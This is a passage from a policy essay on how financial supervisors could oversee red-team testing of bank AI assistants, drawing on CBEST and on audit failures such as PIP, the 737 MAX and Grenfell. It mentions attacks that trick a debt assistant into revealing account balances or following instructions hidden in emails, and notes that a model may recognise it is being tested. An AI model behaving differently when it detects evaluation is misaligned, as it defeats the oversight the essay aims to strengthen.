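A cyber test has a definite target. The attackers either reached the payment system or they didn't, and a supervisor can understand that result without knowing how they did it. Obtaining the balance of a dummy account is also a definite target, but giving harmful debt advice isn't, because two experienced advisers may disagree about whether an answer is harmful. The bank can ask advisers to write down specific failures in advance, such as telling a tenant in arrears to pay her credit card first. Testers can then aim for those failures, but the list will only include ones that somebody has already thought of.

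CBEST supervisors also seem to mostly avoid the hardest problem in AI testing, which is how to interpret a test that finds no weaknesses. The 469 red team successes in 13 tests gave them lists of weaknesses, and they can watch the banks fix them. The bank that reports 300 failed attacks on its assistant gives its supervisor no such list, and asks for a conclusion about safety that CBEST was never designed to provide.

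Repairs are also less certain for AI. A bank can often fix a cyber weakness with a small change to its code or settings, and a tester can confirm that the fix works. Many well-known AI weaknesses have no complete fix. Sinha and colleagues give the example of images altered to fool AI classifiers, which researchers have studied for more than a decade with little progress. The difference is one of degree, since cyber security also has permanent problems, such as Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors. Security teams respond to these by adding layers of protection and making attacks harder. A supervisor could expect the same of a bank that can't stop its model from being fooled.

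Banks change their computer systems constantly, but they usually decide when. A bank that licenses a model may have less control over when it changes. Testing every three years would be far too infrequent for an assistant whose supplier regularly updates the model, and even a nine-month test could finish after the supplier had replaced the model being tested.

Cyber security is also a much more mature profession than AI red teaming. It has exams, shared tools and accepted rules for reporting weaknesses, while Sinha and colleagues describe most AI red-teaming tools as research code that nobody regularly maintains. The European experience rule would be hard to copy literally, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and very few people have five years' experience of attacking chatbots. CREST's new accreditation for AI testers is a start, but it has far less of a track record than CBEST.

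A bank can keep its security staff unaware of a test by not telling them, but an AI model may work out from the test itself that it is being tested, and no Control Group can prevent that. Attacking the live product through ordinary-looking accounts would make the test harder to recognise, and CBEST already requires testing on live systems unless there is a legal or ethical obstacle.

The supervisor may have no direct power over the developer. CBEST allows a supplier's staff to join the Control Group, but the bank has to arrange it. DORA gives European authorities direct powers over technology suppliers that they designate as critical. They can demand documents, carry out inspections and fine a supplier that refuses up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay (EUR-Lex). The fines stop after six months, so they can total no more than two days' turnover. To inspect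 premises outside the EU, the authorities also need the supplier's consent and no objection from the other country. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (2026) expected the first designations under the country's own regime later in 2026.

### What AI supervisors could copy

The most useful part of CBEST to copy is its timing. A CBEST supervisor comments on the scenarios before the attack, when a missing one is easy to add. A supervisor who first sees a chatbot's threat model in the finished report can only ask the bank to start again. For the debt assistant, an early meeting with a debt adviser, a fraud investigator and one AI specialist might take an afternoon. If the scenarios left out instructions hidden in emails, the testers could add them the same week.

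The leg-up would also work well. If testers fail to fool the assistant after a reasonable effort, the bank could let them write the assistant's instructions, as though an attacker had already taken control of it. The testers could then check whether the bank's own software still blocks access to a stranger's account. The result would depend much less on the testers' skill, and it would remain useful after the developer changed the model. The leg-up wouldn't help with bad advice about debt, because there may be no second barrier between the assistant's answer and the customer.

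Supervisors need no AI knowledge to enforce several CBEST rules. When testing an AI system, a bank could give its supervisor access to draft reports and weekly updates, and require testers to report any pressure to soften their findings. The testers could also say what they would have tried with more time. The evidence would be easier to follow than in a CBEST test, because anyone can understand a conversation in which a chatbot gives away a customer's balance, whereas a supervisor would learn little from a page of command lines.

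The bank would need the developer's permission too. CBEST contracts keep testers from breaking computer misuse law, but Sinha and colleagues note that the usage policies of leading AI companies often don't protect researchers who test their models in good faith. A supervisor could ask to see written permission before the test begins, since testers who fear losing their accounts may avoid the most revealing attacks.

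Banks that use the same model could share some of the testing. DORA allows pooled tests, in which several firms that depend on one technology supplier take part together, and at least one scenario must target the supplier's own systems. Twenty banks with assistants built on the same model could pay for one deep test of the model and then test their own products separately. Together they would have more bargaining power with the developer, and an attestation could let the FCA, the PRA and foreign authorities rely on the shared part. But a weakness the shared team missed would remain in all twenty assistants, so the banks should still use different teams for their own products.

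Supervisors could not give every chatbot this much attention. The latest CBEST report covers 13 tests, while the FCA supervises tens of thousands of firms. A full test would make sense for an assistant that can move money for millions of customers, with a shorter retest whenever its model or the actions it can take change. For a small lender's chatbot that gives out opening hours, a supervisor could reasonably accept a written threat model and a few transcripts.

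## Outsourced assurance in implants, aircraft, cladding and pollution control

CBEST lets bank supervisors follow a hired team's work from the first scenario to the last repair. Regulators of implants, aircraft and building products have often relied on private certifiers, or on the manufacturer itself, with much less supervision. Courts and official inquiries have examined in detail how some of these arrangements failed.

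### Certifying PIP's paperwork

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants worldwide until 2010, when French inspectors discovered that it had been filling many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. To sell implants in Europe, PIP needed a certificate from a notified body, the European counterpart of Britain's approved bodies. PIP chose and paid its certifier, a large German testing company called TÜV Rheinland.

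TÜV reviewed PIP's design file and audited its quality system, the procedures that are supposed to make every implant match the design. It announced its visits in advance, and PIP's founder later told police that staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. TÜV has maintained that its job was only to inspect the manufacturing process, never to check actual implants, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).

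European judges largely agreed about what the law required. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had sued TÜV for €40,000. According to Brick Court Chambers' summary of the case, she argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown TÜV that PIP was not using an approved silicone. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body such as TÜV has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check the manufacturer's business records, but must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations if it has evidence that a device may not comply.

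French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV had seen such evidence. A court found TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned the appeal ruling in 2018. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that TÜV's French subcontractor had said it checked PIP's raw material records. The judges reasoned that it should then have investigated further, and might have discovered that PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. Medical Xpress (2018) reported that TÜV called the fraud "undetectable". An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence rejected that view in February 2021, in a case brought by more than 13,000 women. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the court found an "obvious discrepancy" between purchases and production. Le Quotidien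 du Médecin reports that France's highest court has since definitively confirmed TÜV's liability.

Checking PIP's gel purchases would have exposed the company and required no knowledge of silicone. A bank supervisor can check a red-team report in a similar way. Suppose a bank reports 5,000 automated attacks on its debt assistant. If an average prompt and answer total 1,000 tokens (the fragments of text by which developers charge), the attacks should have used about five million tokens. A usage bill for one million would mean that most of the attacks never happened. The model developer's records are better evidence than the bank's own, just as the gel supplier's invoices would have been better than PIP's.

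After the scandal, the European Commission recommended in 2013 that notified bodies carry out unannounced audits, in which they would compare purchases of key materials with output. A supervisor could similarly retry a few attacks on a chatbot without warning, through untraceable accounts like those Ofcom plans to use.

These checks are less informative for AI. They could establish whether PIP used the approved gel, but a bill that matches a red-team report shows only that somebody sent 5,000 prompts, not whether the prompts were good tests. The checks can also expose a lie like PIP's, but a bank with a weak red team probably believes its own report, in which case all the paperwork will match.

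The French rulings may also change how testing firms describe their work. TÜV's statement that it had checked the records helped make it liable, so a cautious firm will be tempted to promise less. The law firm CMS warns in *French PIP/TÜV decision* that a certifier may be unable to use a manufacturer's fraud as a defence if a thorough inspection could have uncovered it. A supervisor should therefore read the scope of a tester's report before its conclusions. A firm that writes "We reviewed the bank's testing process" is describing the kind of work TÜV says it did for PIP, which doesn't mean that anyone attacked the assistant.

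### Boeing's engineers as the regulator's representatives

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but Boeing employees did much of the work. US law lets the FAA delegate tests and approvals to the manufacturer's staff, known as authorised representatives. They act for the FAA while the manufacturer pays them, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) called an inherent conflict of interest. The FAA could still examine anything it considered risky enough, but it relied heavily on Boeing to point out what was new or dangerous.

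Boeing did not classify MCAS as a safety-critical system. Good Morning America quotes the committee's preliminary finding that Boeing played down MCAS's status as a "new system" to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. Boeing later extended MCAS to work at low speeds, and the FAA staff who decided how much training pilots needed did not know about the change.

Some of the authorised representatives knew about the dangers. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic, according to the committee's *Final Committee Report*. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds, as Business Jet Traveler notes. Four representatives knew of the test, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside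 Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor readings, but these didn't reach the FAA either. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, but based it on interviews with senior officials and about 600,000 pages of documents, according to Fortune (2020).

PIP's certifier had not looked at the product. Boeing's representatives knew the product very well, but what they knew stayed inside the company.

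Congress tightened the arrangement in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve new representatives individually and assign its own safety advisers to keep in contact with them. The Act bars manufacturers from interfering with the representatives' work and requires them to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must also check manufacturers' assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain decisions on critical design features. It still delegates a great deal. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against representatives, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and furloughs.

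Like Boeing's representatives, a bank's model validators and a developer's in-house red team know the system best, and their employer decides their pay. The MCAS case suggests that a supervisor should also examine how the bank classifies changes. If the bank lets its debt assistant agree repayment plans for the first time and records this as a "minor update", the supervisor should ask who chose that classification and how much validation the bank avoided as a result.

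Assumptions about people deserve the same attention. Boeing's safety argument depended on pilots reacting within a few seconds. The bank's argument may depend on an adviser noticing a bad repayment plan before approving it. The bank can time its advisers and count the bad plans they approve, and a supervisor can understand the results without any knowledge of AI.

However, a sector regulator is in a weaker position than the FAA was. Authorised representatives formally act on the FAA's behalf, while a bank's red teamers work only for the bank. The FAA also employed engineers who could have judged the simulator result if someone had sent it to them. The FCA might receive an equally candid warning about a chatbot and have nobody available to judge how serious it was.

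### Grenfell Tower's fire certificates

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people in June 2017. A recent refurbishment had covered the building in panels of two thin aluminium sheets with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. The public inquiry's final report in 2024 found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the panels and insulation. This dishonesty was "one very significant reason" why the tower had combustible cladding, according to Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report*.

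Arconic made the panels, Reynobond 55 PE. Builders could rivet them flat to a wall or have a fabricator fold them into boxes called cassettes, which performed far worse in fire tests. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* explains that Arconic sold the panels in Britain with a certificate issued in January 2008 by the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which assesses construction products. The certificate relied on a European fire grade of B, on a scale from A1 down to F. Global Insulation reports that Arconic hid very poor test results from the public and from certifiers.

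Inside Housing reports that the cassette failed another test in 2011. In November 2013, the riveted panel earned a C and the cassette an E. Arconic downgraded both forms to E in January 2014 and told its sales teams to stop using the B grade from February. In April, its British salesperson still supplied the old certificate to the team refurbishing Grenfell Tower, without mentioning the change. Harley, the cladding contractor, received it on 23 April and passed it to the main contractor and the architects. At least three firms therefore received a genuine certificate from a respected body after its main fire grade had lapsed.

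Two insulation makers misled buyers in other ways. Celotex failed a full-scale test of a wall in 2014, then passed the next test after adding fire-resistant boards at critical points. It left the boards out of its description of the tested wall. Kingspan used a 2005 test of one wall to market its insulation for tall buildings in general, although it later changed the product. The inquiry also criticised the BBA and the Building Research Establishment, which ran fire tests.

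A developer's red-team report can be passed along in much the same way, to a software supplier, then a bank, then the FCA. Each recipient may assume that the previous one checked whether the report still applied. A supervisor can avoid this by asking the organisation that issued the report whether the result is still current and whether any later test went worse. The Celotex case is a reason to ask what the bank added to the assistant for the test and removed afterwards. The Kingspan case is a reason to check whether the bank red-teamed one assistant and cited the result for every product built on the same model.

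Testing AI differs from testing cladding in two ways. A drop in fire rating from B to E would alarm anyone who knows the scale, but red teaming has no such grades, and a worse result may mean only that the second team was better. Building and burning a full-scale wall is also slow and expensive, while a bank can rerun several hundred prompts in an afternoon, so the bank has much less excuse than a builder for relying on an old result from a different configuration.

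### What disasters leave out

Inquiries follow failures, so PIP, Boeing and Grenfell can't show how often outsourced assurance works. After the House report, the FAA said its certification processes "have consistently produced safe aircraft designs" (AirlineGeeks, *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*). The FAA was defending itself, but US airlines did go from February 2009 to January 2025 without a major fatal crash. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers deserve much of the credit, and both MAX aircraft that crashed belonged to foreign airlines. Even so, that record would be hard to explain if delegated certification usually failed.

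Outsourcing gives the checking to people who know the technology, as in CBEST, and lets a small regulator cover a large industry. *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016) identifies conditions under which better labour standards in suppliers' factories are more likely to accompany companies' codes of conduct and private monitoring. It helps a regulator to know which terms make a private inspector reliable, and a field experiment in India has tested some of them.

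### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, many of the most polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor to visit three times a year and measure their emissions. The rules were strict on paper. Each audit team needed relevant science and engineering degrees and had to be recertified every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors could lose their certification for filing inaccurate reports.

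None of this made the reports reliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently reported readings they had not taken. The state's Pollution Control Board trusted the reports so little that it hardly reviewed them.

For *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the Board to change the terms. They randomly placed about half of all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for two years.

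| | Ordinary audits | Audits under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | Random assignment |
| Payment | The plant pays a negotiated price, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund pays a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well readings match the repeats |

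Under the ordinary rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often only just within it. The new rules cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Duflo and colleagues also found the improvement within firms that worked under both sets of rules at once, so the new rules had not simply attracted more honest firms.

Average pollution at the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), mostly at the plants with the highest readings. The Board reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so these plants risked the most if their pollution was reported accurately.

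The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped in its own right. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the numbers. If plants had kept choosing their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still have won business. Random assignment at the old price would have left auditors without enough money to do the work. So a regulator that copied only one change, such as central payment, could not count on an improvement close to 80%.

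The FCA could copy the first two parts fairly directly for red teaming. It could assign each bank a tester at random from a vetted pool and pay the tester a fixed fee from an industry levy. The pool would first need to be sorted by subject knowledge, since a team that knows nothing about debt would be a poor choice to test the debt assistant.

Repeat tests are harder to copy in red teaming, because two good red teams may find different flaws, whereas two readings from the same chimney ten days apart should be similar. Consider a tester who writes ten careless reports a year, each missing a serious flaw. If a second team rechecks a random 20% of reports and always finds the flaw, the careless tester has about an 11% chance of going undetected all year (0.8¹⁰). If the second team finds the flaw only half the time, the chance rises to about 35% (0.9¹⁰). Even when the second team finds a flaw,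 the first may have missed it despite working carefully.

An accuracy bonus could also backfire. A bonus for each flaw found would encourage testers to report trivial ones, while a bonus for agreeing with the second team would encourage everyone to use the same list of attacks. A bonus for finding flaws that the regulator had planted would avoid both problems. Better reports would not necessarily make chatbots safer, though. Gujarat's regulator could compare a reading with a legal limit and close the plant, but the FCA has no equivalent limit for a chatbot.

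The ordinary audits in Gujarat also support the concern that certifying AI testers would not change their incentives. Gujarat already had auditor qualifications, certification and compulsory rotation when 29% of these audits gave false assurance.

### Who inspects the factory

Factory audits suggest that the choice of auditors matters as well as the money. Many international companies hire auditors to check whether their suppliers follow rules on working hours, safety and child labour. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits in 66 countries, all by one large auditing firm. They compared audits of the same factory over time, so lasting differences between factories can't explain the results.

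Auditors reported 6.5 violations per audit on average, and 8% fewer when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer did. This effect is far smaller than the one in Gujarat, but the figures measure different things, because Duflo and colleagues changed several rules at once and checked the reports against independent readings. Short and colleagues had only the auditors' reports.

Teams also reported 4% fewer violations when they included someone who had audited the factory before. A returning auditor may have grown friendly with the managers or keep looking in the same places. Mixed teams of men and women reported 7% more violations than all-male teams. Teams whose best-trained member had taken nine courses in auditing skills reported about one more violation than teams whose best-trained member had taken two, but graduate degrees made no clear difference. This suggests that a regulator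 should ask about red teamers' practice in attacking similar systems before asking about their academic qualifications.

Short and colleagues could not run an experiment, so something they did not measure may explain part of these patterns. A higher count of violations also isn't always better, because a locked emergency exit might count as only one violation among many. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits, weeks after auditors had certified its working conditions.

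Auditors also found fewer violations each time they returned to a factory, with nearly three fewer on the fourth audit than on the first. The factories may have fixed the problems or learned what to hide. A bank's record is similarly ambiguous if its red team finds 14 flaws one year, nine the next and four the year after. A supervisor could ask the bank to add a tester who has not seen the earlier reports. If that tester quickly finds six flaws that the others missed, the decline probably reflects the team's testing more than improvements in the assistant.

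This comparison is limited because factory auditors work from a code of conduct that defines violations in advance, while red teamers often have to decide what counts as a failure as they go. Red teamers may therefore report fewer failures because that judgement has changed, even with the same assistant and testers.

### Inspecting the auditors of company accounts

Companies choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, but in 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect American auditors. Its staff select some of a firm's audits, mostly by risk, and examine the files. The most serious finding, that the auditor did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion, is close to a finding of inadequate red teaming.

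Inspectors reached that finding in 23% of the 780 audits they partly reviewed in 2025, down from 38% in 2024 (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). The rate was 8% for the four largest US firms, 32% for small American firms outside the global networks, and 58% for similar firms abroad. Because inspectors look for risky audits, these rates probably overstate how often ordinary audits fall short. They are still sobering, since company auditors have professional exams, detailed standards and far more experience than anyone who tests chatbots.

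Accounts can be correct even when the audit was deficient. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, says that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms in 2025 led to a company correcting its published accounts. This is encouraging evidence for privately paid assurance, although companies correct only the errors that somebody discovers. A weak red-team report may likewise describe a safe assistant, but the supervisor can't tell from the report whether the assistant is safe.

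The sudden improvement has also raised doubts about the inspector. The rate for the four largest firms fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and then to 8%. EY attributes its own fall from 28% to 5% to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, according to Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026). *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the probability that chance explains the four firms' improvement at one in 14,000. It notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission had replaced nearly all of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget, and suggests, while acknowledging that this is speculation, that officials may have removed findings before publication. The PCAOB's chair says the organization is still working out what produced the results.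 By contrast, inspection findings reported by audit regulators internationally rose by one percent in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

Outsiders can at least have this argument about company audits, because the PCAOB must publish its inspection results. A British regulator could start something similar for AI on a small scale by selecting 30 red-team files a year, having experienced attackers judge whether each one supported the bank's claim, and publishing the share that did not. At two days a file, this would take 60 days of specialist time. If the files were a random sample from a large market and a quarter of them fell short, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to show whether inadequate testing is rare or common, but not to rank individual testing firms.

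When the PCAOB criticises an audit, it can point to the written standard that the auditor failed to meet. Red teaming has no settled standard of that kind, so the inspectors would have to publish their criteria before reviewing any files. Otherwise, a bank could dismiss any criticism as one expert's opinion.
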